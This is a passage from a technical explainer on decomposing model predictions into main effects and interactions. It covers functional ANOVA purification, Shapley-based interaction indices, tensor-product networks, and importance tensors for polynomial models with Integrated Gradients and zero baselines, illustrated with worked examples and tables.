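With the correlated features, subtracting the column averages disturbs the rows again, so the algorithm needs more rounds:

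| Round | Both 0 | x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | Both 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.160 | −0.160 | −0.640 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.122 | −0.314 | −0.486 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.108 | −0.369 | −0.431 | 0.092 |
| Limit | 0.100 | −0.400 | −0.400 | 0.100 |

Each round after the first removes 64% of the remaining error. The paper states that the amount left to move at least halves with each iteration, but this fails when features are strongly correlated. If each pair of equal values had probability 0.475 and each pair of unequal values 0.025, the correlation would be 0.9 and a full round would remove only 19% of the error. In the paper's simulations, the first iteration moved almost everything, but the weights were uniform or random, with no correlation built in.

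A triple of features has a cube of numbers instead of a table. The algorithm fixes the values of two features, averages the line of cells along the third, and moves that average into the table for the two fixed features. It repeats this in all three directions until every line averages to zero. It then purifies the pairs, which now include what came from the triple, and then the main effects. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, purifying x₁x₂x₃ gives a constant of ⅛ and seven terms that each take the values ±⅛: three main effects, three pairs and one triple.

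### How much purification changed real models

How much purification changes a model depends mainly on how the model was trained. Explainable boosting machines fit main effects before pairwise interactions, which leaves little for purification to move. Ordinary boosted trees with two splits do not fit main effects first, so a main effect can easily end up inside an interaction.

The paper shows this with plots for three datasets. In one model of California house prices, the unpurified surface for latitude and longitude puts the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. This error comes from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco and disappears after purification.

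A second set of models imitates COMPAS, a reoffending risk score used in US bail decisions. Many main effects taken directly from boosted trees had the opposite sign to those in other models. After purification, the main effects of two-split trees agreed much better with those of the other models. The choice of weights also changed the size of the main effects, but the paper is inconsistent about whether it changed their signs.

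Purification did not visibly change the age curve of the boosting machine that predicted deaths in intensive care, but it did change the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appears in many interactions. Near a value of 50, the shape of that curve also depended on the weights. Purified curves were sometimes more jagged than the originals because they showed noise already in the model that the interactions had hidden.

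The same conditions can be used to split a model that wasn't built to be additive. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues estimated the terms of XGBoost models and neural networks on six datasets. Main effects, with pairwise interactions where needed, explained between 85% and 99% of the variance in the predictions. These figures probably understate how much the low-order terms can explain, because the estimation method is rough. It recovered only 94% of the variance for a neural additive model of house prices, when the correct figure was 100% because that model contains only main effects.

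In their study of categorical features, main effects reproduced almost all the variance for a mushroom classifier. At the other extreme, main effects reproduced only 0.3% for a network that recognises poker hands, because one card reveals very little about a hand.

### Tensor-product neural networks

Purifying a neural network afterwards is expensive, because its surfaces are not tables. Park and colleagues estimate that computing purified pairs for all n training cases takes time proportional to n². Their tensor-product neural network avoids this step by using only building blocks that already average to zero. The building block for one feature is a smooth step:

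φ(x) = 1 − σ((x − b)/γ) + c σ((x − b)/γ)

The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. The parameter b sets the position of the step, and γ sets its width. The block therefore goes from 1 on the left to c on the right. To make the block average to zero, the network sets c = −(1 − η)/η, where η is the average of σ over the feature's distribution. For example, if the step is sharp and 20% of cases lie above it, η is 0.2 and c is −4, so the block's average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.

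A main effect is a weighted sum of such steps. An interaction is a weighted sum of products, each with one step per feature. Each step averages to zero over its feature, so a product also averages to zero over any one of its features. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the positions, widths and weights without breaking the zero-average condition. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the same building blocks in a Bayesian version.

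The averages use each feature's own distribution and ignore correlations, so the network satisfies the conditions for independent features but not Hooker's. For the correlated product, its interaction term would be ±0.25 instead of 0.1 and −0.4.

Park and colleagues tested whether the sizes of the fitted terms could be used to identify which terms a simulated function contains. They measured this with AUC, which here is the chance that a term in the true formula ranks above one that is not.

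| Simulated function | Measure | Tensor-product network | Neural additive model | Neural basis model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AUC for finding terms | 1.000 | 0.330 | 0.522 |
| 1 | Prediction error | 3.483 | 3.474 | 3.511 |
| 2 | AUC for finding terms | 0.943 | 0.311 | 0.481 |
| 2 | Prediction error | 0.076 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| 3 | AUC for finding terms | 0.956 | 0.381 | 0.477 |
| 3 | Prediction error | 0.161 | 0.183 | 0.137 |

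On the first function, the three models predict almost equally well, but the neural additive model's ranking of terms is worse than random. This is probably because its surfaces absorbed the main effects, which makes pairs that do not interact look important. The comparison used the terms as trained. Purifying the other two models first would have been a fairer test of how well they had learned the function.

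The tensor-product network's terms also varied less between training samples. Park and colleagues trained each model on ten random samples and measured how much its terms differed between samples, with 0 meaning no difference. Among models with pairwise terms, the tensor-product network scored lowest on all nine datasets. On California house prices, it scored 0.035, against 0.071 for the neural additive model and 0.075 for the neural basis model. It was about as accurate, with an average rank of 3.11 among ten models, level with XGBoost.

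The zero-average condition explains only part of this stability. Removing it from the tensor-product network raised the instability score by 69% on house prices and 30% on wine quality. When Park and colleagues purified the other networks after training, the main effect of latitude still scored 0.067 and 0.104, compared with 0.006 for the tensor-product network. A unique split always gives the same function the same terms, but networks trained on different samples learn different functions, so their terms can still differ.

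On the same task, a feature can have opposite effects in models with similar accuracy. Park and colleagues trained tensor-product networks to classify celebrity photographs as male or female from attributes such as lipstick. In one network, wearing lipstick raised the score for male. Forcing this effect and those of several other attributes to point the other way changed accuracy only from 98.5% to 98.4%.

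### Whether any weights are the right ones

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* argues that the correct weights are the true distribution of the data. This suits a description of how predictions vary across a population, because common cases count for more than rare ones. The true distribution is seldom known, so the paper tries three substitutes: the observed frequencies, equal weights for all cells, and a mixture of the two. Observed frequencies give no weight to an empty cell, so the conditions do not restrict the interaction there. Equal weights avoid this problem but count impossible combinations as much as common ones.

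The model contains no such distribution. Its formula gives a prediction for every input, however rare, and a new set of patients doesn't change those predictions. Enouen and Liu, in *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability*, distinguish explanations that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data", and blame confusion between the two for many unnecessary debates. When the question is why one patient's score differs from another's, the second patient is a sensible reference input, and the population's distribution has no obvious role.

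A poorly chosen split can lead to false conclusions when comparing populations. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) argues this about widely used splits, including functional ANOVA. It can happen with conditional averages, which gave the unused feature x₂ a main effect of ±0.3 in the earlier example, where f = x₁. Suppose that x₂ is 1 for half of one population and 90% of another, while x₁ has the same distribution in both. The average outcome is the same in both populations, but the split attributes an increase of 0.24 to x₂ and an equal decrease to the interaction.

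Hooker's conditions avoid that error, which makes them a better default than conditional averages for correlated features. But the decomposition they give still depends on the population. For Park and colleagues' function x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ with independent features, the main effect of x₁ has a slope of 1 plus the average of x₂. The slope is 1 where x₂ averages 0, and −2 where it averages −3. Each curve is correct for its population, so a hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere should recompute the curves for its own patients, even if it leaves the model unchanged.

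## Dividing an interaction among its features

A unique split does not give each feature a single score. The pneumonia model has a curve for age and a surface for age and cancer, and the surface's value depends on both features. A single score for age requires a choice about how much of that value to count, and the model's predictions do not determine that choice.

In the earlier example of x₁x₂ with independent features, when both features are 1, functional ANOVA attributes ¼ to each feature alone and ¼ to their interaction. Crediting the whole interaction to x₁ would give scores of ½ for x₁ and ¼ for x₂, while dividing it equally gives each feature ⅜.

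### The Shapley value

Equal division follows from the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe it as a procedure:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start with a prediction that uses none of their values. Add the features' values one at a time, and credit each feature with the change it causes.
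3. Average each feature's credit over all possible orders.

In the example, the prediction is ¼ with neither value, ½ with one and 1 with both. The first feature in the order therefore adds ¼ and the second adds ½. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so each scores the average of ¼ and ½, which is ⅜.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets these four conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the starting value. Features that the model treats alike must score the same, and a feature that never changes the prediction must score zero. If a model is the sum of two others, its scores must be the sums of theirs.

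When the terms of an additive model are available, there is no need to go through the orders. The Shapley value of a feature is

main effect + ½ × (sum of its pair terms) + ⅓ × (sum of its triple terms) + …

and so on up to the largest group. The fractions come from the orders: a triple term enters the prediction only when the last of its three features arrives, and each feature is last in a third of the orders.

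This form needs much less computation. For a black-box model with 30 features, an exact calculation needs predictions for more than a billion subsets of features, while an additive model of order 2 has at most 30 terms that involve age. Software for black-box models therefore usually samples the subsets. The popular program KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear model to the sampled predictions and reports its coefficients. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) add interaction terms to that fit and then divide each one equally among its features, which made the estimates more accurate in their tests. Many programs sample each subset together with its complement, the features left out of it. They proved that KernelSHAP then gives exactly the same estimates as a fit that includes all pairwise interactions, without fitting any, which explains why this common sampling method works so well.

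The Shapley value compares predictions only with and without each feature's value, so it divides x₁x₂² in half, just like x₁x₂. Other methods divide interactions unequally. Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, moves all the features together in a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and adds up each feature's effect along the way. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) shows that, starting from zero, integrated gradients gives a third of x₁x₂² to x₁ and two thirds to x₂. This division depends on how the dataset records x₂, though it may seem fairer because x₂ enters twice. If the dataset recorded the square of x₂ instead, integrated gradients would give each feature half for the same predictions, while the Shapley value would stay the same.

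Baniecki and colleagues also propose directional scores that measure how much one feature changes another's score. For integrated gradients, the influence of x₂ on the score of x₁ is a third of the interaction, and the influence of x₁ on the score of x₂ is two thirds. For Shapley values, the two influences are always equal.

### A value function for every split

The second step of Shapley's procedure needs a prediction from only some of the features. A value function supplies it, for example by filling in the missing features from a reference input, or with marginal or conditional averages. Bordt and von Luxburg place two conditions on it:

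- With all the features available, the value must equal the model's prediction.
- With only a group of features available, the value may depend only on the values of that group at the input being explained.

They proved that value functions of this kind correspond one-to-one with splits of the model into terms. A group's term is its value minus the terms for all smaller groups within it, as before. Adding up all the terms whose features belong to the group recovers its value. Choosing a value function for Shapley values therefore means choosing a split, even if nobody looks at the terms.

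The choice affects the scores. In the earlier example of correlated features, where x₁x₂ averages 0.4, three of the splits give these scores for a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0:

| Split | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal averages | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| Conditional averages | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
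| Hooker's conditions | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.40 | 0.05 | −0.45 |

The score for x₁ is four times as large with conditional averages as with marginal averages. Hooker's conditions give the same scores here as marginal averages, though the terms that produce them are quite different.

Two programs can therefore report different Shapley values for the same boosting machine, and both can be correct. Dividing the machine's stored surfaces equally among their features gives the Shapley values for whatever split the software stored, while KernelSHAP normally uses marginal averages. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) uses a third, causal value function, based on what would happen if someone set the chosen features to their values.

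### Scores for groups as well as features

An explanation can also keep some interactions instead of dividing them all. Bordt and von Luxburg defined n-Shapley values, which score every group of up to n features. At n = 1, they are the ordinary Shapley values. At n = 2, each pair's score is its own term plus half of every three-feature term that contains it, a third of every such four-feature term, and so on. Half of the pair's score is then subtracted from the Shapley value of each of its two features, so that the total stays the same. Larger values of n continue the process, with corrections that use the Bernoulli numbers (1, −½, ⅙, 0, …). When n reaches the number of features, the scores are the component functions.

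For example, suppose that a model's only term, apart from its constant, is a triple with value 1:

| n | Each feature | Each pair | The triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⅓ | – | – |
| 2 | −⅙ | ½ | – |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to 1. The features score −⅙ at n = 2 although the model has no main effects, so a negative score for a single feature need not mean that the feature lowers the prediction on its own. (The general formula printed in the paper's main theorem contains a slip. It would give +1/12 instead of −⅙, and the total would be 1.75. The paper's definition gives the values in the table.)

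### When an explanation recovers the model

Bordt and von Luxburg's recovery theorem concerns an additive model of order n explained by n-Shapley values of the same order. Under either of two conditions, the score of every group equals its component function:

- The value function uses marginal averages. The features may depend on each other in any way.
- The value function uses conditional averages, and the features are independent.

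The proof relies on the link between value functions and splits. The n-Shapley value of a group is the group's own term in the split plus shares of the terms with more than n features. If the split has no such larger terms, the value equals the group's own term. The two conditions ensure that the value function does not create larger interactions than the model contains.

When features are correlated, conditional averages can create interactions that the model does not contain. Bordt and von Luxburg give the example of the model x₁ + x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. Splitting this model by conditional averages produces an interaction term, −ρ(x₁ + x₂), and the Shapley value of x₁ is (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂. If ρ = 0.8 and x₁ = 1, this value is 1.0 when x₂ = 1 and 1.8 when x₂ = −1, although x₁ contributes 1 to the model's output in both cases.

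The theorem recovers the terms of the decomposition that corresponds to the value function. For a model with only main effects, these terms are the model's curves, shifted so that each averages to zero. If the model also includes pairwise interactions, the terms can differ from the surfaces the software stored, because part of a surface may move into the main-effect curves.

Bordt and von Luxburg also checked the result with KernelSHAP, which only approximates Shapley values. They trained a boosting machine without interactions on US census data to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. For the feature they plotted, the KernelSHAP scores of the test cases lay almost exactly on the model's curve, including its jumps.

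*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) studies conditional averages with correlated features, the case that the theorem leaves out. Enouen and Liu train an additive model to predict with different features hidden each time. This training purifies the terms, and the model can then produce Shapley values in a single pass.

To decide whether to trust Shapley values on a dataset, they also suggest training an additive model with only main effects and checking whether it is as accurate as the black box. Passing this test is not enough when features are correlated. For example, an additive model fits x₁ + x₂ perfectly, but its conditional Shapley values still mix the two features. This is consistent with a theorem in the same paper, which shows that a model with only main effects can have interactions in the conditional split when features are correlated.

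### When the model's order is higher

The Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap also score groups of features up to a chosen size, and the recovery theorem covers both. Both indices agree with n-Shapley values if the explanation's order is at least the model's. They differ when the model contains interactions larger than the explanation's order.

Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the Shapley-Taylor index to give each group below the maximum size exactly its own term and to divide everything else among the groups of the maximum size. In an order-2 explanation, each feature's score is therefore its main effect, and all the triples and larger interactions are divided among the pairs.

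*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) instead finds the scores that best reproduce the value function: for any subset of the features, the scores of the groups inside it should add up to roughly the subset's value. It minimises the weighted squared error over all subsets and requires an exact match when all the features are present and when none are. If every group is a single feature, the scores are the ordinary Shapley values.

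The following table shows what each method does at order 2 with a single term of value 1:

| Method | Triple: each pair | Triple: each feature | Four features: each pair | Four features: each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley values | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1/3 | −1/4 |
| Faith-Shap | 1/2 | −1/6 | 3/10 | −1/5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

For the triple, the true value is 0 until all three features are present. Faith-Shap's scores add up to −1/6 with one feature present and 1/6 with two, so it is slightly wrong in both cases. Shapley-Taylor's scores add up to the correct value of 0 with one feature, but to 1/3 with two.

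Tsai and colleagues argue for Faith-Shap with an example of 11 people working on a task. Each person adds 1 to the payoff and each pair subtracts 0.2 because people get in each other's way, except that a person working alone achieves nothing. All 11 together achieve 11 − 55 × 0.2 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, since that is what a person achieves alone, which leaves nothing to divide among the pairs, so they also score 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which is close to how the payoff works for most group sizes. The example is designed to favour Faith-Shap, but Shapley-Taylor would still better serve a reader who wants to know what a feature does on its own, because Faith-Shap's single-feature scores include parts of larger interactions.

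*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that an earlier program for computing Faith-Shap exactly built a table whose size grows as 4 to the power of the number of features, or about a trillion entries for 20 features. The paper's own method computes the scores for 20 features in under ten seconds once it has the value of every subset. Obtaining those values still takes 1,048,576 evaluations of the value function. *SPEX* (2025), which describes the program that TabDistill uses to score interactions, gives formulas for converting one set of estimated coefficients into any of these indices, so the indices can be compared without further queries to the model.

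### What a single score hides

Models that behave differently can have the same scores. At (1, 1), both features score ⅜ in the product x₁x₂ and in the linear model ¼ + ¾(x₁ − ½) + ¾(x₂ − ½). The two models also have the same average and the same prediction at that point. If x₁ then changes to 0, the product falls to 0 but the linear model falls only to ¼. A user could not predict from the scores which of these will happen.

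Interactions can also cancel out within a feature's score. Suppose age has no main effect for a patient, but has a pair term of +0.6 with cancer and another of −0.6 with blood pressure. The score for age is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, the same as for a feature the model ignores. Without the cancer term, it would be −0.3. Bordt and von Luxburg draw each feature's score as a stack of positive and negative bars, with one colour for each interaction order. Such a plot would reveal the cancellation, but it does not show which features interact.

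Fumagalli and colleagues compare three ways of counting interactions in a feature's score in their work on functional ANOVA. A pure effect leaves interactions out, a partial effect divides each one equally among its features, as the Shapley value does, and a full effect gives each feature the whole of every interaction it takes part in. For x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with independent features that average zero, the three scores of x₁ at (1, 1, 1) are 1, 1.83 and 3. A large difference between the scores suggests interactions. Pure and full effects each need only two evaluations of the value function.

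They applied this to a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews, using the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The pure effect of "but" was negative, while its partial and full effects were positive. The word had strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable", which fits its role in reversing the first half of the sentence. However, comparing the three effects would not reveal the cancellation in the age example, because all three are zero there.

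Even a feature's score together with its interaction can be ambiguous. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, compares a model that outputs 1 if either feature is 1 (OR) with one that outputs 1 only if both are (AND). With independent features that are 0 or 1 with equal probability, the two models give:

| Case | Main effect of x₁ | Main effect of x₂ | Interaction | Score of x₁ |
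|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both features 1 | +¼ | +¼ | −¼ | ⅛ |
| AND, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 | +¼ | −¼ | −¼ | ⅛ |

In the OR case, x₁ is unnecessary because x₂ already produces the output. In the AND case, x₂ prevents x₁ from having any effect. The two cases have the same score for x₁ and the same interaction, and differ only in the main effect of x₂.

Oh's method labels each feature in a prediction as inactive, acting alone, or having its effect amplified, made redundant, blocked or reversed by the other features. To choose the label, it compares the feature's effect on its own, its effect alongside the other features, and the effect of the other features without it. On eight real datasets, between 45% and 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical Shapley values received different labels, though the exact share depends on how large an effect the user requires for it to count. Applying the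 same labels to Shapley interaction values worked about as well, so the extra information does not depend on Oh's particular way of measuring effects. A reader of an additive model can make these distinctions from its list of main effects and interactions, without dividing the interactions among features.

### How much interaction ordinary classifiers contain

How much these losses matter in practice depends on how much of a model consists of interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg measure this by the average number of features per term, where larger terms count for more:

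degree = Σ |u| · E|fᵤ(xᵤ)| / Σ E|fᵤ(xᵤ)|

Here |u| is the number of features in group u, and E|fᵤ(xᵤ)| is the average absolute value of its term over the data. The degree excludes the constant, so a model with only main effects has degree 1. The product x₁x₂ with independent features has degree 4/3, because its two main effects and its interaction are all the same size.

The comparison covered four types of classifier: a boosting machine with only main effects, XGBoost, a random forest, and nearest neighbours, which classifies a case by the labels of the most similar training cases. The four datasets covered income, commuting time, credit risk and iris species. None had more than ten features, so an exact calculation needed at most 1,024 subsets.

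The boosting machine was fairly competitive on accuracy. On the more complex datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate, but accuracy did not reliably increase with the degree of interaction. Nearest neighbours had a very high degree and tended to be less accurate than the boosting machine. Four small datasets are too few to establish a general relationship between degree and accuracy. Bordt and von Luxburg add that a high degree does not always make a model hard to explain, since a nearest-neighbour prediction can be explained by showing the similar cases. The degree also depends on the value function. With conditional averages and correlated features, even a model with only main effects can have a degree above 1.

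Sampling error can also look like interaction, because every value in the calculation is an average over a sample of cases. For the nearest-neighbour model of commuting time, one main effect was 0.113 with 500 cases per average and 0.117 with all 133,549, while one of the small four-feature terms fell from 0.0043 to 0.0005. Each error is tiny, but ten features form 210 groups of four, so the errors together can make a model appear to rely on interactions it does not have. With 5,000 cases per average, the overall results were almost the same as with the full data.

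A test on chequerboard functions shows how the problem grows with the order. The output of these functions alternates between 0 and 1 from one cell to the next in k dimensions, so the only term besides the constant is an interaction among k features. Bordt and von Luxburg estimated all the terms of such functions with ten features, using between 100 and 1,000,000 cases per average. With small samples, false lower-order terms appeared. For an interaction among three features, the false terms vanished as the sample grew, and the estimate became precise. For seven features, they reliably detected the interaction but could not estimate it precisely with any reasonable number of cases. One likely reason is that the term for seven features combines 128 averages, each with its own sampling error, while the term for three features combines only eight.

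## The importance vector and tensor of a polynomial model

An explanation of a prediction from SPAM, or from its image version TPAM, can keep interactions whole or divide them among the features. Dubey and colleagues keep interactions whole, explaining a SPAM prediction with a list of single features and pairs. Chen and colleagues divide them, which gives one score for each entry of the input.

### A list of terms or one score per entry

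For an order-2 SPAM, the list contains wᵢxᵢ for each single feature, where wᵢ is its order-1 weight, and

(Σ λuᵢuⱼ) × √(xᵢxⱼ)

for each pair, summed over the directions u and their factors λ. The square root comes from geometric rescaling. Dubey and colleagues describe this expression as the interaction between the two features, but it is half of what the model adds. Each pair occurs twice, as i with j and as j with i, so a list with one entry per pair needs a factor of two. Products of a feature with itself belong with that feature's own contribution.

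Take the model 0.8x₁ − 0.1x₂ + 0.4(√x₁ + √x₂)² at x₁ = 0.25 and x₂ = 1. Its score of 1.0 has six parts:

| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| x₁, order 1 | 0.2 |
| x₂, order 1 | −0.1 |
| x₁ with itself | 0.1 |
| x₂ with itself | 0.4 |
| x₁ with x₂ | 0.2 |
| x₂ with x₁ | 0.2 |

The largest entry in this table is the one that pairs x₂ with itself. Merging the entries that depend on the same features gives 0.3 for x₁, 0.3 for x₂ and 0.4 for their interaction, which is now the largest. Merging can therefore change which entries a reader sees when an explanation shows only the top few.

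A list of pairs is impractical for images. The 784 pixels of a small digit image form 306,936 pairs, and no single pair means much. Chen and colleagues instead give entry i of the input the score

sᵢ = Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ uₖᵣ,ᵢ xᵢ (uₖᵣ·x)ᵏ⁻¹

where k is the order, r numbers the directions at that order, and uₖᵣ,ᵢ is the weight of entry i in the direction. For SPAM, the scores form an importance vector. For TPAM, they form an importance tensor with the same shape as the image. With geometric rescaling, the k-th root of each entry takes the place of the entry itself. In the example, x₁ scores 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.5 and x₂ scores −0.1 + 0.4 × 1 × 1.5 = 0.5. Each score is the feature's own 0.3 plus half of the interaction.

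The scores always add up to the prediction minus the constant. For one direction, only the factor uᵢxᵢ in λuᵢxᵢ(u·x)ᵏ⁻¹ differs between entries. It sums to u·x over all entries, so the total is λ(u·x)ᵏ, which is what that direction adds to the prediction. The same holds for every direction and order.

For example, the product x₁x₂, without rescaling, has the two directions from earlier, (1, 1)/√2 with λ = ½ and (1, −1)/√2 with λ = −½. At (1, 1), u·x is √2 for the first direction, which gives each feature ½ × (1/√2) × √2 = ½. For the second direction, u·x is 0, so it adds nothing and the scores are (½, ½). At (3, 5), neither direction divides its part equally: the first gives the features 6 and 10, and the second gives them 1.5 and −2.5. Each feature still scores 7.5 in total, which is half of the product.

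A classifier has one tensor per class, and these tensors need comparing because the usual conversion from class scores to probabilities depends only on the differences between the scores. If a pixel adds 0.5 to the scores for both "3" and "8", it appears as positive evidence in both tensors but has no effect on the choice between the two digits. Subtracting the tensor for "8" from the tensor for "3" shows which pixels favoured "3" over "8".

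For colour images, Chen and colleagues usually add up the scores of the colour channels to get one number per pixel. This can also hide effects, because a pixel with +0.3 for red and −0.3 for blue looks the same on the map as a pixel the model doesn't use.

### Deriving the formula

The importance formula is a special case of Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the score of feature i for a function F and a reference input z as

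(xᵢ − zᵢ) × the average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line from z to x

They averaged the gradient because its value at the input alone can be misleading. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x caused the whole change from the reference value of 0. The average gradient between x = 0 and x = 2 is ½, and multiplying it by the change in x, which is 2, gives the correct score of 1.

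For a polynomial without rescaling and a reference input of all zeros, the average has a simple form:

1. The derivative of λ(u·x)ᵏ with respect to xᵢ is kλuᵢ(u·x)ᵏ⁻¹.
2. At a fraction t of the way from zero to x, every entry is t times its final value, so the derivative is tᵏ⁻¹ times its value at x.
3. The average of tᵏ⁻¹ for t between 0 and 1 is 1/k.
4. Multiplying the average derivative by xᵢ therefore gives λuᵢxᵢ(u·x)ᵏ⁻¹, which is the direction's part of the importance formula.

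The order-k part of feature i's score is thus xᵢ times the partial derivative of the order-k terms with respect to xᵢ, divided by k. Without the division, x₁x₂ at (1, 1) would give each feature a score of 1, and the total would be twice the prediction. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved the same result for any function whose output is multiplied by αᵏ when its input is multiplied by α.

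Geometric rescaling removes the division. If every entry of the input doubles, each k-th root grows by a factor of 2^(1/k), so its k-th power doubles. Apart from the constant, every order now grows in proportion to the input, as a linear function does. The score of entry i is therefore xᵢ × ∂P/∂xᵢ, or gradient times input. In the earlier example, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 2.0 at x₁ = 0.25, so the score is again 0.5. One gradient calculation gives the whole tensor, while Integrated Gradients for an ordinary network usually needs 20 to 300.

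Most neural networks lack this property because each layer adds constants, called biases. Hesse and colleagues compared gradient times input with Integrated Gradients on three image classifiers and found average relative differences of 79% to 98%. For versions trained without biases, the differences were at most 1.2%. Removing the biases lowered the share of images with the correct class among the top five guesses by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points.

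The derivation also shows that the scores depend only on the polynomial, so two training runs that find different directions but produce the same function have identical importance tensors. For non-negative inputs, moving weight between a feature's order-1 term and the feature's rescaled product with itself changes the unmerged list of contributions but not the predictions or the tensor.

For neural SPAM, the formula still works with each feature's learned curve fᵢ(xᵢ) in place of xᵢ, and the scores still add up. But a feature scores zero where its curve crosses zero. Training determines that crossing point, which can differ between orders. Integrated Gradients from an all-zero input would usually give different scores for this model.

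### Where the scores differ from Shapley values

Integrated Gradients divides a product of features in proportion to their exponents, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Distributing Synergy Functions*. The Shapley value measured from zero divides it equally. For x₁²x₂ at (2, 1), where the product is 4:

| Method | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Importance formula | 8/3 | 4/3 |
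| Shapley value from zero | 2 | 2 |

For the Shapley value, whichever feature changes last gets all 4, so each feature averages 2. For Integrated Gradients, both derivatives average 4/3 along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), but x₁ changes twice as much as x₂, so it gets twice the score.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer to divide credit in proportion to the exponents. The Shapley value credits both features equally for x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), which they consider intuitively wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues are more cautious. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit and the Shapley value splits it equally, and they call the preference for either result somewhat subjective. The exponents in a SPAM or TPAM model also call for caution, because they partly reflect how the dataset records a feature.

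At order 2 the two methods agree. Both assign the square of a feature entirely to that feature, and both split a product of two different features equally between them, because the two exponents are equal. This also holds with geometric rescaling. An order-2 importance tensor therefore consists of Shapley values, with an all-zero input as the reference. From order 3 upwards, the methods can differ on products that repeat one feature and include another.

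### What a zero reference leaves out

Every term in the importance formula contains xᵢ, so an entry equal to zero always scores zero. In digit images, the background is usually 0 and ink is positive. A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the gaps on its left side, where an 8 has ink. A classifier may well depend on those gaps, but the importance tensor gives them a score of zero.

The product x₁x₂ shows how much zero-referenced scores can hide. When the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, the product averages ¼ but is 0 at (1, 0). Shapley values measured from the data average are ⅛ for x₁ and −⅜ for x₂, so the low value of x₂ accounts for the below-average prediction. The zero-referenced scores are both 0, which is correct for a comparison with (0, 0), where the product is also 0.

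*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) describes a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's recorded level is 0, which would be fatal, blood sugar gets no score when it is measured from a zero reference. The article shows the same problem in photographs, where Integrated Gradients with a black reference image does not highlight the black parts of a killer whale. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) also reports that maps with a zero reference mostly fail to highlight dark objects.

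A test dataset described in the 2020 article on baselines would make the failure easy to measure. The top left corner of each digit image has a patch whose brightness encodes the digit, from 0 for the first class to 255 for the last. A network trained on these images relies heavily on the patch. For the first class the patch is black, so a zero-referenced map would give it no score, even though it identifies the digit.

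Changing a pixel with a zero score can still have a large effect on the prediction. With geometric rescaling, the prediction can be more sensitive to a black pixel than to a bright one. Raising a black pixel by one grey level out of 255 raises its square root from 0 to 0.063, and the slope at exactly zero is infinite. A program that computes gradient times input literally would have to multiply zero by infinity at a black pixel, so it is safer to use Chen and colleagues' formula, which gives zero.

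The meaning of zero depends on how the data were prepared. Suppose a linear model has a weight of 0.5 per degree Celsius. A patient's temperature of 41.6 °C then has a score of 20.8. If the dataset used Fahrenheit, the same temperature would be 106.88 °F, the equivalent weight would be 0.278, and the score would be 29.7. The constant would fall by 8.9, so the prediction would stay the same. Switching between units that share a zero point, such as metres and centimetres, doesn't change the scores, because the weights adjust to compensate.

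Pixel values have several common scales. If they run from 0 to 1, black pixels have zero importance. If they run from −1 to 1, mid-grey pixels have zero importance, and black pixels can be as important as white ones. In some of their experiments, Chen and colleagues standardise photographs by subtracting 0.485 from the red channel, 0.456 from green and 0.406 from blue, then dividing by each channel's standard deviation. If a polynomial were applied directly to these inputs, brownish-grey pixels would have zero importance. Two people could therefore produce different importance maps for the same photograph from equivalent models without either making a mistake.

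One remedy is to subtract the average from each feature before training. The scores for the product at (1, 0) then become ⅛ and −⅜, the same as the Shapley values measured from the average. This shift changes an ordinary polynomial's weights but not the functions it can express. For a rescaled model, it also changes the functions the model can express, because the roots now apply to different numbers, so the model needs retraining.

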